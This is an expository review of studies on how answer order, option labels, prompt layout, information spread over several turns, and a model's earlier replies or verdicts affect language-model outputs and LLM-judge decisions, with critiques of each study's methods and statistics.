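| B. Paris, A. Rome | First | B | 64% |

Paris averages 72% in first position and 68% in second, so position accounts for a difference of 4 points. It averages 78% when labeled A and 62% when labeled B, so the letter accounts for 16. An ordinary swap would compare only the 80% and the 60%, and could lead a researcher to attribute all 20 points to position. However, lists that begin with B look odd, and a model might respond to that.

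Huang and colleagues labeled the options with letters such as Z and W, which aren't associated with first place the way A is. The models chose between two statements like "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", in both orders and in six languages. On average, they slightly preferred whichever statement came second, by about 55% to 45%. The preference varied more between models than between languages.

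The wording of the question also affected the models' answers. If it asked whether an act was wrong, they leaned towards the statement containing the word "wrong", and likewise for "right". This preference averaged about 58% to 42%, slightly stronger than the preference for the statement listed second. Reversing the order of the statements doesn't remove it, because the matching word is still there, so a researcher also has to ask the question both ways.

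A similar design can separate the effect of document order from the effect of wording. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, a small Gemma 4 model read two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and chose between them. Each pair appeared four times, so that each word came both first and second, and from both the older and the newer source. This canceled out any preference the model had for a particular word. In a pilot without this control, word preference produced a false effect about six times the size of one of the position effects measured later.

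Across the ten conditions, the preference for the first document ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 in log-odds. A model that would otherwise be evenly split would therefore choose the first document's word between 54% and 71% of the time. In the clearest test of position against source, presenting one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update had about four times as large an effect as order.

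The preference for the first document was strongest when the two documents differed only in the recommended word. This could mean that position matters more when little else distinguishes the texts. But the results for documents with varied wording were averaged over two ways of assigning the wordings, which could also have reduced the measured bias, and the study used only 13 word pairs.

### Judges that compare two texts

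Researchers often use one language model, called an LLM judge, to pick the better of two texts written by other models. Early studies mostly found that judges favored the first text, but more recent results depend on how the prompt is laid out.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, which also wrote one of the four sets of summaries. Judges had preferred the longer summary in 74% of decided comparisons, so the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length before testing for position bias. Each judge then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders.

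A consistent judge picks the same summary both times, which means picking a different slot. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same slot both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. The table shows which slot they picked, with the article either before or after the two summaries:

| Judge | Article's place | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% |
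| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary when the article came before both summaries and the second when the article came after them. Calling this judge biased towards the first or last position without describing the prompt would therefore be a mistake.

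Some of the inconsistency is noise. Zarei and colleagues ran identical prompts several times on 50 articles, with the article last. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between runs. That would make about 15% of pairs inconsistent even with no position bias, so noise may explain more than half of the model's 24% inconsistency in this layout. Its nearly equal figures for the two slots fit that explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed only 4.1% of its verdicts between runs, so most of its 33% inconsistency in the same layout probably came from the change of order.

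The researchers suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. If so, we might expect the inconsistent pairs to be more alike than the others, but they were barely more similar in wording or structure. The researchers say that nearly all the pairs were very similar, which leaves little room for a difference. Their explanation is plausible, but this comparison does little to support it.

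The study is recent, but none of its judges is among today's strongest models, so its figures don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would reverse a verdict.

### Allowing a tie

Zarei and colleagues reran the comparisons with "equal" as an added option, which should help if judges guess by position when two texts seem equally good. The judges picked the same slot in both orders less often in seven of the eight settings. But they often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, and when the researchers counted this as disagreement too, the total rose in six settings.

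| Judge | Article's place | Same slot twice, no tie allowed | Same slot twice, tie allowed | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% |
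| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% |

Changing from "A is better" to "equal" is a smaller inconsistency than changing from A to B. If we count it as half a reversal, the tie option changed the scores of the three judges that used it by less than 4 points in either direction. GPT-5-mini's score with the article first, for example, went from 27.1 to 26.0.

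Mentioning a tie in the prompt changed how DeepSeek-V3.1 chose between the two summaries, even though it almost never declared one. With the article first, its rate of picking the same slot twice rose by nearly 17 points.

Ties worked better when combined with a written assessment. The judges first wrote about each summary separately, then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and could call a tie on each. Total disagreement fell to between 11% and 36%, 44% to 65% lower than when the judges compared the same four qualities without a written assessment or a tie option.

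Much of this agreement came from ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would show no order effect but be useless for ranking summaries. The ties may well be correct, since fluent models can write equally fluent summaries, but the researchers had no human ratings to check them against.

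The remaining disagreement was mostly about informativeness, with a median of 43% across the eight settings, compared with 4% for fluency. Judging informativeness means deciding which facts in the article matter most, and two summaries of the same length can include different facts.

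## The same information given at once or over several turns

In the experiments with answer options and pairs of texts, the model got everything it needed in one message. Real users often make a short request, read the reply and then add details they left out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks with the information either in one message or spread over several turns. On average, scores were 39% lower when it was spread out.

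### One problem, five presentations

One task is a grade-school word problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, called shards. The first is the question of how long it will take Jay to get ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. After the first four shards, 3 hours is a sensible answer, but the fifth makes it wrong, so the model has to redo the calculation.

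The experiment had five conditions:

- FULL: the original problem in one message.
- CONCAT: all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- SHARDED: one shard per turn, with a reply from the model after each.
- RECAP: a SHARDED conversation, then a final message that repeats all the shards.
- SNOWBALL: like SHARDED, but each message also repeats the earlier shards.

Comparing FULL with CONCAT shows the effect of rewording the problem as a list of shards, and comparing CONCAT with SHARDED shows the effect of spreading those shards over several turns. RECAP tests whether a model recovers once it has all the information in one message, and SNOWBALL tests whether regular reminders help.

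GPT-4o-mini played the user in the multi-turn conditions. At each turn it chose the shard that best fitted the conversation and rephrased it. For example, if the tested model asked whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user could answer with the melting rate. The tested model was not told that the user would add information later. A conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards.

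A model could answer after every shard, and its best answer counted. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR that this gives SHARDED an advantage, because FULL and CONCAT allow only one attempt.

The order of the shards is unlikely to explain much of the loss. Laban and colleagues kept an instruction only if models scored at least 80% of their FULL score on the list of shards, both in its usual order and with all but the first shard shuffled. This screening also removed instructions very sensitive to rewording, so CONCAT probably performs better here than it would on unscreened tasks.

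### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times for each model and condition, and calculated three measures from the ten scores. Suppose a model's ten summaries of the same documents score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90 out of 100.

- The average is 60.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile, which is 90. It estimates how well the model does on a good run.
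- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or 90 − 20 = 70.

The same average can come from different behavior. A model that always solves six of ten problems and never solves the other four has an average of 60, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that solves each of nine problems on six or seven runs out of ten, and never solves the tenth, can also average 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

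These measures are crude for four of the six tasks, where answers are scored only as right or wrong. A model's aptitude and unreliability on a problem are both 100 whether it solves the problem on 8 of 10 runs or only 2. A drop from 10 successes to 8 leaves aptitude at 100 but raises unreliability from 0 to 100. High aptitude therefore means that a model can still succeed on some runs, even if its chance of success has fallen a great deal.

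### What the models lost

The experiment used about 600 instructions and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
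| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

All the models scored lower on every task they attempted when the information was spread over several turns (SHARDED) than when it was given at once (FULL). When the reworded pieces were given together in one turn (CONCAT), scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. Scores dropped 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%.

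Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the gap between a good run and a bad one was about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able. Part of that contrast comes from how the measures treat right-or-wrong tasks, but the models could often still solve a problem on some runs.

In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into one to eight shards and found that spreading an instruction over two turns was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45 and then to 56. Laban and colleagues write that the number of shards makes little difference beyond two, but GPT-4o's figures suggest that it still matters. They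 note in the published version that they used only instructions with eight shards, which were more complex than average, so reliability might fall less for a simple request in two parts.

When Laban and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, most of the variation in single-turn answers disappeared, but much less of it did in conversations. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in the single-turn setting (FULL), but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in the multi-turn setting (SHARDED), even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. The small differences that remain at temperature 0 matter more in a conversation because an early reply becomes part of the context for everything after it.

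### When the user repeats everything

Laban and colleagues tested RECAP and SNOWBALL with two models on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

RECAP recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and SNOWBALL recovered 18%. In both conditions, the last message contains all the information the model needs, so difficulty recalling earlier messages can't explain the whole loss.

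GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of SHARDED conversations. A conversation ends once the model is right, so the final message in RECAP, which lists all the information again, matters only after a failure. That message raised the score by 17.5 points, so it corrected about 43% of the failures. The same list in a fresh context should have corrected at least 78% of them, since GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time in CONCAT.

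Something in the conversation therefore interfered even after the model had all the information. The model's own wrong answers are an obvious possible cause, but the earlier user messages and the longer context could contribute too. The final message in RECAP also differs from CONCAT by telling the model that its earlier solutions were incorrect. Changing only the model's earlier replies would help separate these causes. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies the effect of a model's earlier replies with the same kind of sharded task.

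### Why the models went wrong

Laban and colleagues propose four causes from an analysis of the conversations.

On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to fill gaps with assumptions, which can conflict with what the user says later. In one conversation about the calories in some pastries, Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four pastries unrelated to the problem and ended by giving the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total.

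Part of the gap between early and late attempts could come from how the researchers measured progress. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if they measured progress as a share of the turns actually taken, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth. The comparison also doesn't show that forcing a model to wait would raise its score by the same amount.

Answers grew longer over a conversation, and final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers. This comparison may be uneven because conversations with many attempts tend to involve instructions with many requirements. But Laban and colleagues found the same pattern among correct answers alone. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL, and correct database queries averaged 129 and 113. This suggests that the models often built on earlier wrong attempts and kept parts they no longer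 needed.

**Neglecting the middle turns.** In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn and the model wrote an updated summary with citations. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% were to documents from the first. The second and third turns each accounted for only 8%. A program had assigned the documents to turns at random, so this is an order effect. It resembles the lopsided U that transformer theory predicts for a single long text. First-turn documents may also have had an advantage because they were the only ones the first summary could cite, and that summary stayed in the context.

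Laban and colleagues compared ten runs of the same model on the same instruction by reply length, so differences between models or instructions can't explain the results. On the Python task, the runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and those with the longest averaged 42.5. Four other tasks showed the same tendency, but on the commands task the runs with the shortest replies did worst, averaging 41.5 against 50.8 for the longest. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. Reasoning models wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, which might be why reasoning didn't protect them. But a complete program is longer than a question to the user, so reply length may partly reflect how early the model tried to answer.

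### Turn boundaries and missing information

In the SHARDED condition, the content is split across several turns, and some of it is missing until the end. The CONCAT condition has neither feature, so comparing the two conditions can't show how much each feature contributes to any difference in results.

Dividing a task into turns does not seem to be harmful unless new information changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues gave models a German document two sentences at a time and asked for a translation of everything so far. A model doesn't usually need the later sentences to translate the earlier ones, so new information rarely makes its earlier work wrong. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when given the whole document at once (FULL) and 40.9 when given it over several turns (SHARDED), and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation and can miss inconsistencies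 between sentences.

A more direct test would replace the model's early answers with a neutral "noted", as in the test of stepwise arguments in the previous section. This would keep the turns but leave the model no early answers to build on. Laban and colleagues tried a milder change, telling GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of 6.7 points on Python functions and a loss of 6.0 on commands. They didn't tell the model to wait, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if it waited.

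*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the original explanation and attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user intends, rather than to a lack of ability. The high CONCAT scores partly support this by showing that the models can do the tasks. Misunderstanding could also explain why a model offers a complete solution when the user has only begun to describe the problem. But the final message in RECAP leaves little to misunderstand, and GPT-4o still did not recover in more than half of the failed conversations.

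The simulated user limits how far the results apply to real conversations. It always supplies all the necessary information eventually, while people often leave some out. In one study that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time. The simulated user also rarely objects to a wrong answer and usually just adds the next detail, whereas a real user might point out the mistake. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger, but a user who corrects the model could make them smaller. In the published version, they describe the experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary dialogue.

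The first shard always states the goal, so the model can try to answer before it has the facts. It might not answer early at all if the user presented the evidence piece by piece and asked for a verdict only at the end, so the results are hard to apply to such conversations.

All six tasks also require the model to produce something, such as a program or a summary. Laban and colleagues expect less trouble when a model picks a category or copies an answer from a text, but they didn't test this, so the 39% loss doesn't estimate how much ratings or yes-or-no judgments would change.

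### Newer models

The published version tests the same 15 models as the 2025 version, all well behind the current leaders. It received one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026. The award committee discussed concerns about the dated models but still considered the method and conclusions relevant to the newest ones (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

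Later tests partly support that judgment. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article describes the loss as the drop from CONCAT to SHARDED, but the original 39% is the drop from FULL to SHARDED. The older models lost about 36% relative to CONCAT, so the improvement may be closer to 3 percentage points than 6.

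In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sharded tasks, which give the information over several turns, from 44.7% to 71.7%. This suggests that much of the problem is learned behavior that further training can change.

### Questions that need a search

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the context. Sharding can affect these systems by changing both what the model reads and what the search finds.

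In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, with seven search systems. They simulated 1.5 million conversations about 750 questions that require combining several facts. One question is who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the sharded version, which splits the question over several turns, the user first asks who married someone, then adds that the husband starred in something, and finally names the series.

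Unlike Laban and colleagues, Handa and Azad arranged the shards in a fixed order, because later ones often refer back to earlier ones. The simulated conversations kept that order in 98.7% of cases, so a change of order can't explain the results.

Answers were scored with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When the system searched with all the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 with the information given at once (FULL) to 38.5 with it given over several turns (SHARDED), a relative loss of 11.7%. The loss was 16.3% when the system searched with only the latest message and 17% without any search.

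The next table separates the loss that appears when the question is turned into a list of shards from the loss that appears when the shards are spread over turns. Negative numbers are gains. The search used all the user's messages so far.

| Search system | FULL score | Loss from FULL to CONCAT | Loss from CONCAT to SHARDED | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
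| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over the seven search systems, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the shards over turns raised them by 0.6. Laban and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly all the loss between CONCAT and SHARDED. Comparing only FULL with SHARDED would have made a loss that came mostly from the wording look like an effect of the conversation.

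BM25's results worsened most because it finds passages by the words they share with the query, and phrases like "that person" and "a certain role" add words that don't help. The share of relevant passages among its top five results fell from 45.6% in FULL to 18.6% in CONCAT. ToG-2, LightRAG and HippoRAG first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, so rewording affected them much less.

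The small average gain from using several turns can hide some harm, because SHARDED gives a system several searches and several chances to answer. In a separate comparison of conversations in which the system had found all the relevant passages, SHARDED scored 11.6 points below FULL. Handa and Azad conclude that models have trouble combining evidence from different turns. But as they describe the setup, the model receives the conversation so far and only the passages found on the current turn, so a passage found earlier may no longer be in the context when the model needs it.

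RECAP worked much better here for some systems than it did in Laban and colleagues' experiments. With three of the models, and with only the final message used for the search, it recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2, but only 7% to 39% for the other four systems. A complete final message can therefore reverse the loss on short factual questions if the search works with that message's wording. Earlier wrong answers may also do less harm when the answer is a name or a date than when it is a program that the model keeps editing.

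A high single-turn score did not guarantee a small loss. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points above Gemma in FULL but was level with it in SHARDED. Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled despite its small average loss. Across all ten models, unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by 1.9.

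## How a model's earlier replies and verdicts affect later ones

A model's reply becomes part of the context for everything it writes afterwards, so an early mistake can lead to later ones even if the user never pushes for a particular answer. This may be why GPT-4o often failed to recover in the sharded tasks even after the user repeated everything, but that experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the model's earlier answers. Other researchers have edited the model's replies and left the user's messages unchanged.

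### Mistakes in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that leaves little to misunderstand. The models received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then wrote the model's earlier replies themselves and put wrong totals in a chosen share of them.

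A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gives the total as 20 instead of 14, and the next word is worth −5, then 15 is a correct reply. Still, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. When the history had no errors, they were also less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself reduced accuracy.

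Sinha and colleagues suggest that training causes this effect. A model learns to predict what is likely to come next, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models were also affected by the earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then had the user pose the same problem again without correcting the answer. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on spatial mathematics and 40% worse on programming. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance fell by at least another 14%. Even when the earlier solution was correct, models tended to repeat its approach and explored fewer alternatives.

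### Replacing every earlier reply

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested five models, some of them recent, on the six sharded tasks of Laban and colleagues. Spreading the information over several turns instead of giving it in one message lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with everything in one message but only the second-smallest drop.

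To find out how much of this came from the models' own replies, the researchers took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its last reply again. The original sharding experiments did not include this test.

Replacing the replies raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7 across 2,973 conversations. The gain is probably real (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1 points), but it is only about a seventh of the 18.6 points that the five models lost on average.

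The average effect was small, but replacement helped greatly on some tasks and hurt greatly on others. It raised scores by 22.3 points when models wrote commands to other software and lowered them by 13.3 when they wrote Python functions. This may be because a draft program contains work that the model still needs, whereas a wrong command is easy to rewrite from scratch, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. Results also differed by model. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points overall, while the other four models gained.

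On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures, a net gain of 108 successes across 1,924 conversations. The percentages make the benefit look larger than it was because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with.

"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than most replies, so the gain could have come from a shorter context. On 264 conversations, the researchers compared the single word with a version that repeated it to match the original reply's word count. The single word produced a gain of 6.9 points, and the repeated version 6.8. Shortening the history therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although the replies were matched by word count rather than token count, and the interval for the difference extends almost 4 points in either direction.

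### Replacing one reply at a time

The researchers also used a method they call Turn Surgery, in which they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", resent the user's later messages, and let the model write new replies. They tried about six of these edits in each of 237 conversations where a model had done clearly worse than when it got everything in one message.

The average edit raised the score by 14.8 points. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. At least one edit helped in 151 of the 237 conversations. On the right-or-wrong tasks, 48.4% of the conversations had at least one edit that turned failure into success.

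Some of these figures could have appeared even if the edits themselves didn't help. All these conversations had gone badly, and a failed answer on a right-or-wrong task can't get any worse. Each edit also gave the model another attempt at the rest of the conversation. If each new attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the edit, six attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations.

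The researchers therefore ran a control called unedited replay on 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations. They left the reply as it was and had the model rewrite everything after it, so any improvement had to come from the new attempt. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher than the unedited ones, with an interval from 2.7 to 15.4. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the control, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. So the content of a single reply can affect the outcome, at least in this model.

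In the same check, replacing the whole history gave a gain of 35.8 points over an unedited replay, far above the 2.7 points for all conversations. The 40 conversations in the check were drawn from those that had gone wrong, which excludes most of the cases where replacement does harm.

Repeated runs of the same edit sometimes gave different results, even at a temperature of 0. The researchers took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 conversations, all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, hurt or changed nothing. Some weakening of the effect is expected when edits are chosen for a large first result, but the disagreement between runs means that one run can't show which reply caused a failure.

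No simple rule identified the harmful replies. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of replacing it, and no measurement taken inside Qwen3-14B identified harmful replies across tasks.

### Ordinary chats and agents

Sharded tasks are artificial, and in real conversations users change the subject or ask things that need no history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used logs of real chats to compare replies written with the full history to replies written with less of it. An LLM judge, GPT-5, chose the better reply. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full, or better. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made replies substantially worse.

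Part of the reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without any history. But earlier replies also made some later ones worse. In one chat, a user with code for a method called UMAP asked to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a UMAP setting when its previous reply was in the context, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

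Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a labeler, Huang and colleagues found this kind of carryover in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%. They then replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages of the same length in the 96 cases from the three main categories, and found no carryover in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacement also removed any false statement that could have carried over. They also don't describe regenerating the replies with the original history, so some of the faults might have disappeared anyway.

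The test on sharded word problems is more informative because the right answers don't depend on a labeler. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies. They also trained a classifier to predict when a model needs those replies. Using it kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. This modest saving suggests that only some replies are safe to drop.

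*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models follow their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it is bad as when it is good, and attributes most multi-turn failures to earlier replies. GPT-4o rated how strongly each final answer followed the previous one. Two attempts by one model at the same problem would probably look alike anyway, so a strong resemblance doesn't prove the first influenced the second.

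Agents, models that act in an environment and receive the result of each action, can build up a long history of similar replies. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a token in the current reply gives extra attention to tokens at about the same place in previous replies, as if the model were copying them. Across eight environments, including a maze and a web shop, Qwen3-8B's average score was 54.4 with its full history, 64.9 with only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the researchers let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one.

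Trimming the history removes the environment's reports as well as the model's own replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. Those reports were sometimes worth keeping. GPT-4o-mini did better on average with trimmed histories, but in two of the eight environments it did best with the full history.

### Unrelated items judged in a row

In all these experiments, the earlier replies mostly concern work still in progress, and a model often has good reason to use them. An LLM judge that assesses a series of separate items in one conversation usually has no such reason. For example, whether one forum comment was acceptable normally has no bearing on whether the next one is.

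In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code were ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each task had 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. Each model judged each item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items. Temkit wrote accurate verdicts into these earlier exchanges, and they were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit repeated each test ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

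A model's most common answer to an item changed in 15.3% of comparisons when it judged the item with a history instead of alone. The share was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Chance probably explains only a small part of this, because in 88% of the comparisons with enough readable baseline answers, the model had given the same verdict every time it judged the item alone.

Temkit summarizes the shift as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The magnitude of d was small overall, at 0.17. It was 0.15 for items on which the model's verdicts were unanimous when it judged them alone, and 0.36 for those on which they were most divided. Verdicts moved an average of 16.9 points in either direction after mostly negative histories, compared with 11.1 after mostly positive ones.

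Increasing the history from 5 exchanges to 50 made almost no difference to the shift, and Temkit has no data for fewer than 5. In the experiments of Nam and colleagues, repeated mistakes did more damage as they accumulated, but those mistakes all concerned a single question. When the verdicts are on different items, another one may add little once the pattern is clear. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception, with the probabilities behind its verdicts on code shifting further after 50 exchanges than after 5.

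In one of two follow-up tests, Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgments with factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. The shift in verdicts on code shrank by roughly three-fifths in Llama 3.2 3B and five-sixths in GPT-4.1 Nano, so most of the shift depended on the earlier exchanges being judgments rather than on the conversation's length.

In the other test, Temkit put five exchanges from a mostly negative history at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 exchanges that was otherwise balanced. The placement made no difference. But a fully balanced history had shifted the same two models by about as much, so the five exchanges may have had no effect in any position.

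### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit concludes that models conform to the verdicts in the history and that even a balanced history pushes them toward "no", but the study's definition of its score implies otherwise. The score is the share of a target answer after the history minus its share without the history. The target is "no" for mostly negative and balanced histories and "yes" for mostly positive ones, so a negative score after a mostly negative history means the model answered "no" less often than it did without the history.

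| Earlier verdicts | Target answer | Average score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

If Temkit applied the definition as written, all three histories pushed the models toward "yes". The first version of the study was inconsistent on this point, and the June 2026 version still is, because it states the definition correctly but labels negative scores as conforming in its chart of the models.

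Other results in the study favor the definition. In an appendix example, a model asked an item alone answered "no" ten times out of ten. After a mostly negative history, it answered "yes" ten times out of ten, and the score is −1. When Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly on code, it rose after both mostly negative and mostly positive histories. The probability started at 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, so it could fall by at most about 14 points. Yet balanced histories of 50 exchanges gave scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, so those scores must be moves toward "yes".

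The overall average of −0.054 adds changes in "no" answers to changes in "yes" answers, so Temkit is wrong to read it as a 5-point move toward "no". Its size is also uncertain, because about 7% of replies contained no readable verdict. Depending on what those verdicts would have been, d could lie anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32. The problem with the sign doesn't affect the share of changed verdicts or the comparison of negative with positive histories, because neither depends on direction.

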